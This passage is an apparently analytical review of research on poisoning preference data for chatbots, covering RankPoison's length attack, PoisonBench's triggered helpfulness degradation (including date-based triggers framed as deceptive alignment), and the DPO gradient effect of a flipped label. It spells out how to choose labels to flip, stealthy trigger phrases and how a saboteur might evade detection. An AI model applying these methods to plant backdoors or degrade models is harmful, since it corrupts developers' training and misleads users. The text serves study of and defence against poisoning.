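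The share of pairs in which the longer answer scores higher poorly predicts how long the chatbot's answers become. This share was almost the same with the BeaverDam-7B filter as with no filter, yet the average answer length differed by 25 tokens. The share doesn't measure how much higher the longer answer scores, and PPO responds to the size of the scores.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models for one, two and three passes through the data, and more training did not always strengthen the attack. One pass gave the strongest preference for longer answers on test pairs but the shortest chatbot answers after PPO. Two passes, the default, gave the longest answers and the fewest harmful ones. Running PPO for more than the default single pass made answers longer still and reduced the number of harmful ones, so a developer who ran PPO for longer would have helped the attacker on both counts.

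*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a reason for such irregular results. A flipped label shifts the reward model's gradient by an amount that can be calculated exactly, but the effect on the chatbot then depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the type of model. Wang and colleagues consider this indirect effect the main limitation of their attack. They also report only one number per setting, without error bars, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

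### How many flips were enough

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20% of all labels flipped. At 1%, neither RankPoison nor Random Flip made more than half of the answers longer than the clean chatbot's, and they conclude that RankPoison needs at least 3%, or about 9,900 labels in a dataset of this size.

Half is a strict threshold, because an answer of equal length counts as "not longer". In a later run with Random Flip on another dataset, 42.74% of answers were longer and the average length hardly changed (42.34 tokens before, 42.49 after). A result somewhat under 50% can therefore still occur with a small increase in average length. The 3% is better read as the lowest dose that gave a clear effect in these runs than as a safe limit for other datasets.

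When the attacker flipped more than 5% of the pairs, the share of longer answers fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality filter, which keeps only 25% of the pairs. At a dose of 5%, the attacker flips the fifth of the remaining pairs with the widest length gaps, but at 20% the attacker has to flip four-fifths of them, including many with narrow gaps. A larger attack would need a looser filter, which would probably make the attack somewhat easier to detect.

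The method can also target features other than length. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in the chatbot's responses rose from 1.70% to 76.31%. The same kind of attack aimed at length made responses a third longer. Exclamation marks may be an easier target because producing one takes a single extra token, while a longer answer needs many.

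### Why removing high-loss pairs did little

A developer who suspects false labels can train a reward model, discard the pairs with the highest loss and train again. When Wang and colleagues discarded the worst 5%, average answer length fell from 85.63 to 76.83 tokens, undoing about 40% of the increase caused by the poisoning, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.90% to 11.96%.

The quality filter makes this defence weak. When the two scores are equal, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whichever answer is labelled "chosen". RankPoison flips only near-ties, so its false labels start out close to that value. An honest label has a higher loss whenever the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and the clean model did that in 30% of test pairs. A developer who discards the pairs with the highest loss will therefore throw out many honest labels on hard cases, some of which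 would probably have taught the model something new about safety.

This would explain the extra harm, but Wang and colleagues did not report what the same filtering does to a clean dataset. Their results therefore don't show how much of the rise from 9.90% to 11.96% comes from the lost labels and how much from the remaining poison. They present the test as a first attempt, and it is weak evidence against filtering in general. Random Flip has no quality filter, so it should leave more high-loss labels for a developer to find.

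### Other models and another dataset

| Setting | Longer answer scores higher, clean and poisoned | Average answer, clean and poisoned | Longer than the clean chatbot's | Harmful answers, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 41.52%, 50.17% | 63.10, 85.63 | 73.10% | 7.41%, 9.90% |
| LLaMA-13B | 42.19%, 49.91% | 68.28, 84.53 | 73.69% | 4.71%, 5.37% |
| OPT-6.7B | 39.00%, 40.16% | 54.58, 60.89 | 50.20% | 40.97%, not given |
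| HH-RLHF data | 42.57%, 53.11% | 42.34, 55.12 | 69.11% | 20.75%, 20.42% |

On LLaMA-13B, the attack lengthened the average answer by 24%, less than on the smaller model, and raised the share of harmful answers by under a percentage point. Random Flip raised that share to 12.11%. Two sizes of one model family are weak evidence of a trend, but the larger size did not obviously protect the model.

OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, was much less affected. Its average answer grew by 12%, and only half of its answers were longer. Even without poisoning, 41% of the model's answers were harmful after training on harmlessness data, and Wang and colleagues judged it unfit for the main experiment. Poisoning also barely changed the reward model's length preference. A setup that learned little from the honest labels probably learned little from the flipped ones too. This is poor protection, since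 the developer would lose the benefit of the preference data.

RankPoison was stealthiest on HH-RLHF, of which Wang and colleagues again used only the harmlessness part. Answers grew 30% longer, while the share of harmful answers was slightly lower and the reward model's accuracy slightly higher than after clean training. Random Flip barely lengthened answers and raised the share of harmful ones to 27.81%, so the attack's success on this dataset depended on choosing carefully which labels to flip.

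All four clean reward models favoured the shorter answer, so RankPoison's results come entirely from data that favour shorter answers. Such data are unusual. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 commonly used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones.

### The "How" trigger

In the backdoor version, Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions beginning with "How". Fewer than a quarter of the training examples contain this trigger, so they tightened the quality filter to keep 10% of all pairs. They still flipped 5% of all pairs, which meant changing more than a fifth of the labels on "How" questions.

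| | "How", clean | "How", poisoned | Other, clean | Other, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer scores higher | 32.89% | 64.82% | 43.55% | 44.32% |
| Safer answer scores higher | 70.97% | 60.15% | 69.72% | 70.09% |
| Average answer, in tokens | 65.27 | 80.82 | 62.26 | 71.09 |
| Answers longer than the clean chatbot's | – | 70.15% | – | 54.37% |
| Harmful answers | 1.87% | 2.61% | 8.49% | 14.26% |

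The reward model learned the trigger well. On "How" questions it went from favoring shorter answers to clearly favoring longer ones, and on other questions its preference hardly changed. The chatbot's behavior was less specific to the trigger. Its answers to "How" questions grew by 24%, but its answers to other questions also grew by 14%, and more than half of those were longer than the clean chatbot's.

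This leakage must have arisen mostly during PPO, because the reward model gave little extra reward for length on the other questions. Rewarding length on one kind of question plausibly lengthened answers to the rest because the same parameters produce all of the chatbot's answers. "How" may also be too common a word for the chatbot to treat as a signal. The backdoored chatbot refused "How can I make a bomb at home?" in 87 tokens and the equivalent "What should I do to make a bomb at home?" in 77. The gap was larger for hotwiring, with 110 tokens for "How do you hotwire a car?" and 56 for "Can you help me hotwire a car?"

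The leakage helps an attacker who wants to raise costs, because it lengthens more answers, but it also makes the attack easier to detect. A developer who checked answers to questions without the trigger would see an increase in average length and an even clearer problem in safety tests. Harmful answers to these questions rose from 8.49% to 14.26%, even though the reward model was as accurate on them as before. If fewer than a quarter of the test prompts begin with "How", as in the training data, the overall share of harmful answers is more than 11%, compared with 9.90% for the attack without a trigger, so adding the trigger made the attack easier to find.

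The reward model lost the most accuracy on "How" questions, where it picked the safer answer in 60.15% of pairs instead of 70.97%. Its overall accuracy would fall by less than two and a half points, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss most of the drop. Grouping the test pairs by the first word of the prompt would reveal it. Oddly, the chatbot's answers to "How" questions remained mostly safe, with 2.61% harmful, and it became most harmful on a different group of questions.

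### Did quality hold?

Wang and colleagues claim that RankPoison preserves the overall quality of the model. They support this with three further tests.

The first is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a given text, where lower is better. The test used AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with reference answers written by GPT-4. The poisoned chatbot had a perplexity of 5.80 and the clean one 5.81, which shows that the attack did not damage the model's general grasp of language. But because GPT-4 wrote the text, the result gives almost no information about the answers that the poisoned chatbot writes itself. A chatbot could pad every reply and still predict another model's concise replies quite well.

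In the second test, GPT-4 rated pairs of answers from the two chatbots on a scale of 1 to 10. The poisoned chatbot's answer scored higher on 17.78% of questions and the clean one's on 11.61%, with a tie on the remaining 70.61%. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that the attack made the chatbot slightly more helpful.

The grading instructions weaken that reading, because GPT-4 had to rate "the helpfulness and level of detail" of the responses, giving priority to helpfulness. A longer answer usually looks more detailed, and nearly three-quarters of the poisoned answers were longer, so the wording of the question could easily explain the lead of six percentage points. Wang and colleagues did not correct for length, for instance by asking about helpfulness alone or comparing only answers of similar length.

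This result is also in tension with the purpose of the attack. If GPT-4 was right, some of the extra text was useful, and the attack did more than make answers longer. If GPT-4 was instead rewarding length, the test doesn't show that quality held. The many ties are perhaps the most informative part, as they suggest that most of the added text didn't affect GPT-4's ratings, even with a prompt that favoured detail.

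In the third test, GPT-4 judged whether the poisoned answer was both longer than the clean one and just as harmless. It said yes for 47.77% of RankPoison's answers and 31.89% of those from Random Flip, the comparison attack. Wang and colleagues consider this a success for RankPoison. But by token count, 73.10% of RankPoison's answers were longer. So for at least a quarter of all questions, GPT-4 said no even though the poisoned answer was longer, either because the answer seemed less harmless or because GPT-4 misjudged the length. The test can't distinguish these reasons because it covers both conditions with one yes-or-no question.

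Apart from the rise in harmful answers, none of this shows that quality fell, but the evidence that it stayed the same is thin and comes from a chatbot trained on one narrow task. A company would want to know whether a poisoned model still follows instructions such as "reply in one sentence", and how well it writes code and summaries, where padding does more damage than in a refusal.

### How much access the attacker needs

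Wang and colleagues say that an attacker with access to the whole dataset is the worst case, and they suggest that later research limit the attacker's access to a small portion of it.

An annotator without full access to the dataset could still carry out all three steps on his own share of the pairs, using a public moderation model for the filter. If his share resembles the rest of the data, he would pick out much the same kind of pair, but he would have fewer to choose from. Someone who labels a fifth of the dataset and flips 5% of his own labels changes only 1% of the total, the rate at which the attack failed. To reach 3% of the total he would have to flip 15% of his labels, and to reach 5% he would have to flip a quarter. He would then have to accept narrower length gaps or clearer safety cases, and his disagreements with other annotators would become easier to spot.

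A fifth of a dataset of 330,000 pairs is 66,000 comparisons, far more than most individuals would label. A small group of annotators working together could label that many, as could one vendor among several. In smaller datasets, the same percentages amount to far fewer labels.

### Tests on later models

The closest replication is by Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. They mainly wanted to achieve the same effect with fewer flips, but for comparison they ran an ordinary RankPoison attack with the original settings, a 25% filter and 5% of labels flipped. They trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, and two sizes of Llama 2, from 2023, using DPO instead of PPO.

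For each test prompt, Kusaka and colleagues calculated how much longer the poisoned chatbot's answer was than the clean chatbot's, as a percentage, and averaged these percentages.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) | HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 55% |
| Llama-2-7B | 29% | 108% |
| Llama-2-13B | 25% | 163% |

Every figure is positive, so the attack also works with DPO and on somewhat newer models. The sizes are harder to compare with the original 36%, which is the increase in average answer length, because the new figures average the percentage increases of individual answers. Suppose that one answer grows from 10 tokens to 100 and another from 200 to 220. The average of the two percentages is 455%, but the total length grows by only 52%. Some of the clean chatbots' answers on HH-RLHF contained no tokens, and Kusaka and colleagues had to leave them out. A few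 very short answers could therefore account for much of the 108% and 163%, which also have large standard errors of 36 and 55 percentage points. On the other hand, the cap of 1,024 tokens per answer limits how large the increases can be.

Kusaka and colleagues did not report harmfulness or quality, so their experiment supports the claim that RankPoison lengthens answers but does not test whether the attack is stealthy.

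Kusaka and colleagues' study does extend the attack to a different kind of data. Wang and colleagues used only the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, whereas Kusaka and colleagues mention no such restriction. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trained an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and used it to score 4,000 answers, and the longer ones tended to score higher. Kusaka and colleagues' attack on HH-RLHF may therefore have started from labels that already favoured length, yet it still produced large increases in length. That would count against the idea that an attacker can do little to lengthen answers further with such data. The evidence is weak, because the two studies used different models and Kusaka and colleagues did not measure what the clean labels favoured.

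*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used a newer model, Llama-3-8B, and flipped 6.56% of the labels towards longer answers when training a reward model. It did this to find the flipped labels afterwards, and did not use RankPoison's selection steps. No published test of RankPoison appears to measure both the length and quality of answers when only helpfulness labels are used, or when the model is of the size and kind that companies now deploy.

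## PoisonBench: lower helpfulness when a trigger appears

Wang and colleagues wanted longer answers of unchanged quality. Fu and colleagues instead tried to lower quality, but only when the prompt contained a trigger. Their benchmark, PoisonBench, tests two attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one, the model learns to mention a brand or a political name. In the other, called alignment deterioration, it gets worse at one chosen quality, such as helpfulness, and otherwise behaves as before.

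### Choosing pairs that look evenly matched

The second attack uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which every answer has separate scores of up to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. For each prompt, Fu and colleagues marked the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the others as rejected. This gave them 61,966 training pairs.

To lower a quality $d$, the attacker looks for pairs in which the chosen answer is much better on $d$ but barely better overall. With $r_d$ for an answer's score on that quality and $r$ for its overall score, the attacker ranks all pairs by

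$$r_d(y_w) - r_d(y_l) - \big|r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big|$$

and takes the top 5%, which is 3,098 pairs. The attacker then swaps the labels and adds the sentence "What do you think?" to the end of each prompt. (The paper prints the formula with $y_w$ and $y_l$ exchanged. It seems to use the labels as they stand after the swap, because the answer it calls rejected has the higher average overall score, and in the clean data the chosen answer always scores at least as high.)

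In the poisoned pairs for the helpfulness attack, the chosen answer has an average helpfulness score of 2.43, while the rejected answer has 4.34. Their overall scores are close, at 14.15 and 14.35. If the overall score is the sum of the scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, as seems likely from these figures, the chosen answer scores about 1.7 points higher on the last three combined. A reviewer who judged the answers as a whole would have little reason to dispute the label.

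The selected pairs do differ from typical ones, though. In the clean dataset, a chosen answer's four scores add up to about 18 on average, so pairs in which even the better answer totals 14 are unusually weak.

In one poisoned pair, the prompt asks the chatbot to fill in the missing word in "I made Leroy feel" to match a given emotion. The answer labeled as preferred is "I made Leroy feel delighted. Confidence: 90%", which has a helpfulness score of 1 in UltraFeedback. In the rejected answer, which scores 5, the chatbot fills in "joyful", says how glad it is to help, praises the user for spreading positivity and asks whether there is anything else. Both answers have an overall score of 15, and many people would agree with the poisoned label.

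### What the two scores measure

To score the trained chatbots, Fu and colleagues used ArmoRM, an open reward model that rates each quality separately. They call the damage attack success (AS) and the absence of side effects the stealthiness score (SS):

$$\mathrm{AS} = r_d^{\text{clean}} - r_d^{\text{trigger}}, \qquad \mathrm{SS} = 1 - \big|r_d^{\text{no-trigger}} - r_d^{\text{clean}}\big|$$

Here $r_d^{\text{clean}}$ is the average score of a chatbot trained on clean data, and the other two terms are the poisoned chatbot's average scores with and without the trigger. The published tables show all values multiplied by 100.

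For Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, the helpfulness attack had an AS of 57.72 and an SS of 99.68. The clean chatbot scored 64.11, so the poisoned one scored about 6.4 when the prompt ended with "What do you think?" Without that sentence, its score stayed within 0.32 points of the clean chatbot's. The SS uses the absolute value of the difference, so you can't tell from it whether the chatbot got slightly better or worse.

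Calculating either score requires a matching chatbot trained on clean data, which a developer who has only the poisoned data cannot produce. The SS also measures only the quality under attack. If a chatbot stayed as helpful but became less accurate at arithmetic, its SS for helpfulness would not change.

### Helpfulness fell far more than honesty

The attack lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points across the 22 models. The table also shows how the two answers in the poisoned pairs differed.

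| Quality under attack | Fall with the trigger, in points | SS | Score gap within poisoned pairs | Words in newly chosen and newly rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21.2 to 57.7 | 99.1 to 100.0 | 1.91 | 163, 230 |
| Instruction-following | 15.3 to 47.5 | 97.7 to 99.9 | 2.44 | 178, 173 |
| Truthfulness | 1.9 to 20.1 | 98.1 to 99.9 | 2.29 | 205, 155 |
| Honesty | 0.2 to 11.6 | 96.8 to 99.9 | 2.31 | 174, 163 |

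Fu and colleagues report that truthfulness and honesty were less affected but do not explain why. The size of the difference within each preference pair cannot be the reason, because the honesty pairs differ more on honesty than the helpfulness pairs do on helpfulness.

The published examples suggest a possible reason. One honesty pair asks for a summary of a hypothetical book. The answer that scores 1 for honesty gives the summary, and the one that scores 5 first tells the user that no such book exists. A truthfulness pair asks for a deliberately implausible answer to how often a man was born. "A thousand times a day" scores 1 for truthfulness and "He was born once" scores 5. In both pairs, the low-scoring answer does what the user asked. A chatbot trained to prefer such answers would learn to play along with fiction and trick questions, but that would do little to make it lie when someone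 asks about a medicine. Two examples can't establish how common such pairs are, so this remains a conjecture.

Another possibility is that a chatbot can be unhelpful on almost any prompt, for example by stopping after one line, but can be untruthful only where there is a fact to get wrong. Length may also matter. In the poisoned helpfulness data, the chosen answers are on average 67 words shorter than the rejected ones, whereas in the clean data they are about 53 words longer. If ArmoRM gives longer answers higher helpfulness scores, a terse chatbot would score lower just for being brief. But length cannot explain everything, because instruction-following fell almost as far with pairs of nearly equal length.

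Fu and colleagues do not report how long the triggered answers were. If the answers followed the length pattern in the training pairs, the attack on helpfulness would have made them shorter, so they took less compute to generate, the opposite of RankPoison's effect. The attack on truthfulness would have made them longer, so a monitor that tracked only length could miss one attack and catch the other.

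The size of the helpfulness loss also depends on the judge. ArmoRM predicts the kind of helpfulness score that UltraFeedback contains, and the attacker used those same scores to pick the pairs. A fall from 64 to 6 therefore shows that the chatbot learned to write answers that would get low helpfulness scores in UltraFeedback. Some of those answers may be correct but curt, like the one about Leroy. No human judges read them, so the loss to users could be smaller than the drop in score.

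### Larger models had further to fall

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to poisoning. Results for brand and name insertion were mixed. Larger models were mostly more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. Larger models lost more helpfulness in five of the six families that PoisonBench tested at several sizes. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the loss grew steadily from 35.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 55.8 at 32 billion.

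The larger Qwen-2.5 chatbots lost more helpfulness because they started higher, so that trend is limited evidence that they are more vulnerable. From 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the clean chatbots' helpfulness scores rose from 46 to 65, while the triggered chatbots' scores stayed between 10 and 14. Each size lost between 75% and 82% of its clean score.

The exception is OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 1-billion-parameter version fell to about 11 points, but the 7-billion version fell only to 28. The larger version's clean score of 49 was also the lowest of any model near its size, so it may have learned less from the preference data in general. OPT-6.7B showed similar resistance to RankPoison, which was also of little practical use.

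Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested only one model above 30 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to full training of much larger commercial models.

### The same attack on another dataset

The alignment-deterioration results described so far come from models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Fu and colleagues also ran this attack on HH-RLHF, using Llama-2-7B and five training methods.

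| Method | How it differs from DPO | Fall in helpfulness with the trigger | SS | Change in helpfulness without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 37.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the two answers | 29.5 | 78.6 | 21.4 |
| rDPO | Corrects for a known rate of random flips | 37.7 | 91.1 | 8.9 |
| SimPO | Drops the reference model and adjusts for length | 32.9 | 91.5 | 8.5 |
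| SLiC-HF | Stops pushing once the gap is wide enough, and adds imitation of the chosen answer | 37.3 | 91.0 | 9.0 |

PoisonBench concludes that IPO resists the attack best, since helpfulness fell least with the trigger. But IPO also had the largest change without the trigger, and because the formula takes the absolute value, we can't tell whether helpfulness rose or fell. If it fell, the chatbot had already lost 21 points on ordinary prompts, and the trigger lowered helpfulness by only another 8. If it rose, the trigger made a difference of 51 points.

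Either way, the attack was much less stealthy here than on UltraFeedback, where no model's helpfulness moved by more than a point without the trigger. A developer could notice an unexplained change of 9 to 21 points on ordinary prompts. When the same researchers attacked harmlessness on HH-RLHF, the SS stayed above 98, so the problem was specific to helpfulness. They do not explain why. The near-perfect stealth in their main results may depend on UltraFeedback, whose separate scores let the attacker choose evenly matched pairs.

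rDPO, which was designed to handle wrong labels, did no better than plain DPO. It assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but in this attack the wrong labels are all on prompts that end with the same sentence.

### When the chatbot learns the preference but doesn't act on it

A later experiment with DPO had a much weaker effect. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who offers training data that raise a model's benchmark scores and contain a backdoor. Most of the paper's tests use example answers, and in those the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new prompts with the trigger.

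They then used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, on HH-RLHF preference pairs, 10% of which they had poisoned. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer criticized AI without being asked to, and the rejected answer gave similar information neutrally.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the model finds the chosen answer more probable, before and after DPO | 6.5%, 98.7% | 1.3%, 99.6% |
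| Answers to new prompts about AI that are negative, before and after | 1%, 30% | 1%, 7% |
| Helpfulness win score against HH-RLHF's own chosen answers, before and after | 39.4%, 40.4% | 58.2%, 76.5% |

Both models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly, but it rarely affected the answers they generated. Wu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cause is DPO's loss, which depends only on how the chosen answer compares with the rejected one.

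Training can reduce the loss while making the chosen answer less probable. In an invented example, the logarithm of a model's probability is −60 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one, and training moves them to −65 and −90. The chosen answer is now far more probable than the rejected one, so the loss is small. But it is also less probable than before training, and the model will mostly write something else.

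Memorisation is another possible explanation. The 98.7% and 99.6% come from pairs that the models had trained on, and Wu and colleagues did not measure the preference on new pairs. They also ran each setting only once.

The PoisonBench attack used half the share of poisoned pairs and had a far larger effect, but the experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. One difference that may matter is that a negative opinion on AI is specific content the chatbot has to produce, whereas an answer can be unhelpful in many ways. If DPO works largely by making the rejected answer less probable, it suits an attacker who marks good answers as rejected and doesn't care what replaces them.

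The brand attack in PoisonBench fits this conjecture. With the same trigger sentence, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned Tesla in only 3.4% more of its answers in the brand attack, while its helpfulness fell by 57.7 points in the helpfulness attack. But the two attacks used different datasets, and some models inserted some names very readily.

Attacks that trained a model to insert a name could also make its answers less helpful as a side effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the clean Qwen-1.5-14B's answer more helpful than HH-RLHF's chosen answer in 58% of comparisons, but this fell to 26% after the attack that made the model mention Trump. Phi-2, a smaller model that hardly learned to insert the names, didn't become less helpful.

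PoisonBench's best-known result is a log-linear relation between the dose of poison and its effect, but the paper did not test this relation for helpfulness. Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of how often a chatbot mentioned Tesla or Trump rose roughly in a straight line with the share. There is no reason to expect the same curve for helpfulness, because a score of 64 can fall by at most 64 points, while a name that almost never appears in clean answers can become hundreds of times more frequent.

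### Triggers that users type, and triggers that wait

Like "How" in the RankPoison backdoor, "What do you think?" is a trigger users type anyway, so a tester who happens to end a prompt with it could also discover the backdoor.

Phrases similar to the trigger also lower helpfulness, but by less. The helpfulness of Llama-3-8B fell by 48 points with the original trigger sentence, 19 with "What are your thoughts?" and only 2 with "How do you see it?"

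In the brand attack, more unusual triggers mostly worked better. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla in 5.6% more answers after "What do you think?", but in 94% more after "energy saving mode" and 97% more after "SUDO". Few customers would type either of the last two, so an attacker who wants to reach ordinary users has to accept a weaker trigger. Fu and colleagues did not run this comparison for helpfulness.

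A date used as a trigger would reach every user without anyone having to type it. PoisonBench poisoned 3% of a dataset, adding "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" to the poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 to the clean ones. It then tested the models with years they had not been trained on.

| Helpfulness when the prompt gives the year as | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
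| Llama-3-8B | 63.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 62.7 | 63.1 | 18.8 | 17.9 | 18.7 | 18.7 |

Both models responded to 2020 as they did to the clean years and to 2027 as they did to the poisoned ones. Version numbers gave a similar result. After training with versions 0.8 and 0.9 on clean prompts and 1.1 and 1.2 on poisoned ones, Qwen-1.5-14B scored about 62 on prompts with version 0.6 and 37 on prompts with version 1.4. Llama-3-8B fell less, from 63 to 56.

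Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once people use it. A simpler reading is that the models learned to tell earlier years and version numbers from later ones, which requires no intention to deceive. The practical risk is the same either way. If an operator's software adds the date to every prompt, a chatbot could pass all its tests before release and become much less helpful when the year changes. Testing with future dates in the prompt would expose the problem.

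### Covert in the data, obvious in the answers

Fu and colleagues say they chose the pairs to make the attack "as covert as possible". The swapped labels are hard to dispute, and on UltraFeedback the chatbot behaves normally without the trigger. But a fall from 64 points to 6 is noticeable to the person who gets the answer, so the attack stays hidden only because most prompts don't contain the trigger.

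Average helpfulness over all users can still look normal. If one prompt in a hundred ends with the trigger, a loss of 57.7 points on those prompts lowers the overall average by about 0.6. An attacker could lower the average equally by making every answer 0.6 points worse. With the trigger, a few users get useless answers, and their complaints may help someone find it. If every answer were slightly worse, users would have nothing specific to complain about, and a tester would need a great many prompts to detect the loss.

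A saboteur of a commercial chatbot might prefer a small loss of helpfulness on every prompt, but that is much harder to achieve with the same number of swapped labels. In PoisonBench, nearly every training prompt that ends with "What do you think?" has a swapped label, so there are almost no unswapped labels to counteract the poison on those prompts. Without that sentence in the prompts, about 59,000 unswapped labels would counteract the same 3,098 swaps.

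### What random mistakes cost

Researchers who study annotators' mistakes have measured the effect of wrong labels without a trigger. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model to stand in for a perfect annotator and label pairs of summaries and chatbot replies. They then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, used DPO to train T5-Large, an old model with 770 million parameters, and counted how often its answers beat those of the model before DPO.

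When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the chatbot when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse than its starting point at 50%, where the labels are random. A stronger KL penalty did not help.

Random labeling mistakes do little damage at first because the correct labels outweigh them in training. If 10 of 100 similar pairs have the wrong label, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by 80, compared with 100 if there were no mistakes. With 45 wrong labels, the margin is only 10, and a few more mistakes remove most of it.

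This matters for an attacker because real data already contain many mistakes. Gao and colleagues collected estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in developers' data are wrong. Suppose the share is 25%. Flipping another 5% of the labels at random raises it to only 27.5%, because some flips correct a mistake. An attacker who flips only correct labels raises it to 30%. On Gao and colleagues' curve, either change would probably lower the win rate by less than 5 points. The same attack would do more harm to a dataset with 40% mistakes, and finding wrong labels there would not surprise anyone.

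Small amounts of poisoned data also had little effect in newer experiments. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and compared it with the same model trained on the original labels. A Skywork reward model judged the answers to 2,000 prompts.

| Labels flipped at random | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
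|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against DPO on the original labels | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

The figures are averages over three runs, and 50% means no loss. They are probably the best current estimate of a uniform loss from random flips, though they come from a small model and an automatic judge.

When 5% of the data is corrupted, the share PoisonBench used, the loss is hard to detect. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trained the same small model with several methods designed for noisy labels and compared each with ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. With 5% of labels flipped, rDPO won 49.4% of comparisons and another method, Dr. DPO, won 51.3%. With 30% flipped, they won 26.9% and 33.8%. The test set, Vicuna, has only 80 questions, and each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

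### When the mistakes share a direction

An attacker can choose which labels to flip instead of flipping them at random. Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of labelling mistake and found that the kind made little difference at a given error rate. But two of the three mainly affected close comparisons, and none consistently favoured a trait such as length or bluntness.

Luo and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the true preference, and compared random flips with flips that share a direction. When the flips were random, the preference that DPO learned pointed about 22 degrees away from the true one. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the error grew to about 34 degrees, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. Random flips mainly weaken what a model learns, while systematic flips also teach it something false. However, the simulation used a simple linear model,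 and Luo and colleagues tested their language model only with random flips.

There is less evidence from language models. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the pair and found that both DPO and SimPO deteriorated rapidly as the share of flips grew, while methods designed for noisy labels deteriorated somewhat less. The RankPoison experiments are also suggestive. Random Flip changed 5% of the labels without any trigger, always in favour of the longer answer, and the share of harmful answers nearly doubled. This increase is much larger than one would expect from 5% of unrelated mistakes, although the model, training method and measure were all different.

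A saboteur who wanted slightly worse answers everywhere could flip 10% of the labels at random. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that this would lower the win rate by about 4 points, and the flips would look like ordinary carelessness. Flipping labels so that they always favour the less helpful answer should do more damage per label, but it would leave a pattern that a developer could look for. PoisonBench's selection rule would supply suitable pairs, and an attacker who left out the trigger would not have to edit the prompts. Fu and colleagues did not test this, so how much helpfulness would fall is unknown.

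## How many labels an attacker has to change

Flipping some labels, such as those on pairs of responses that differ greatly in length, affects a reward model far more than flipping others, so two attackers who flip the same fraction of labels can do very different amounts of damage.

Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes have a similar weakness because they also use the Bradley–Terry formula. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes a way to find the most influential votes, remove them and recalculate the ranking.

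### What one flip does to the gradient

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* works out the effect of a single flip on a simplified chatbot. Each answer has a fixed list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$, its features, which might stand for length, politeness or anything else. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$, one per feature, and the chatbot's probabilities are

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta^\top \psi(x,y)}$$

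This kind of model is called log-linear. The difference in features between the chosen and the rejected answer is $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$. The DPO loss on the pair is then $-\log\sigma(z)$, with $z = \beta\, v^\top(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$.

With the correct label, the gradient of this loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v$. A flip reverses the signs of both $z$ and $v$, so the gradient becomes $\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

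$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v + \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v = \beta v$$

because $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$ always sum to one. The weights $\theta$ have dropped out, so the flip changes the gradient by the same vector at every point in training.

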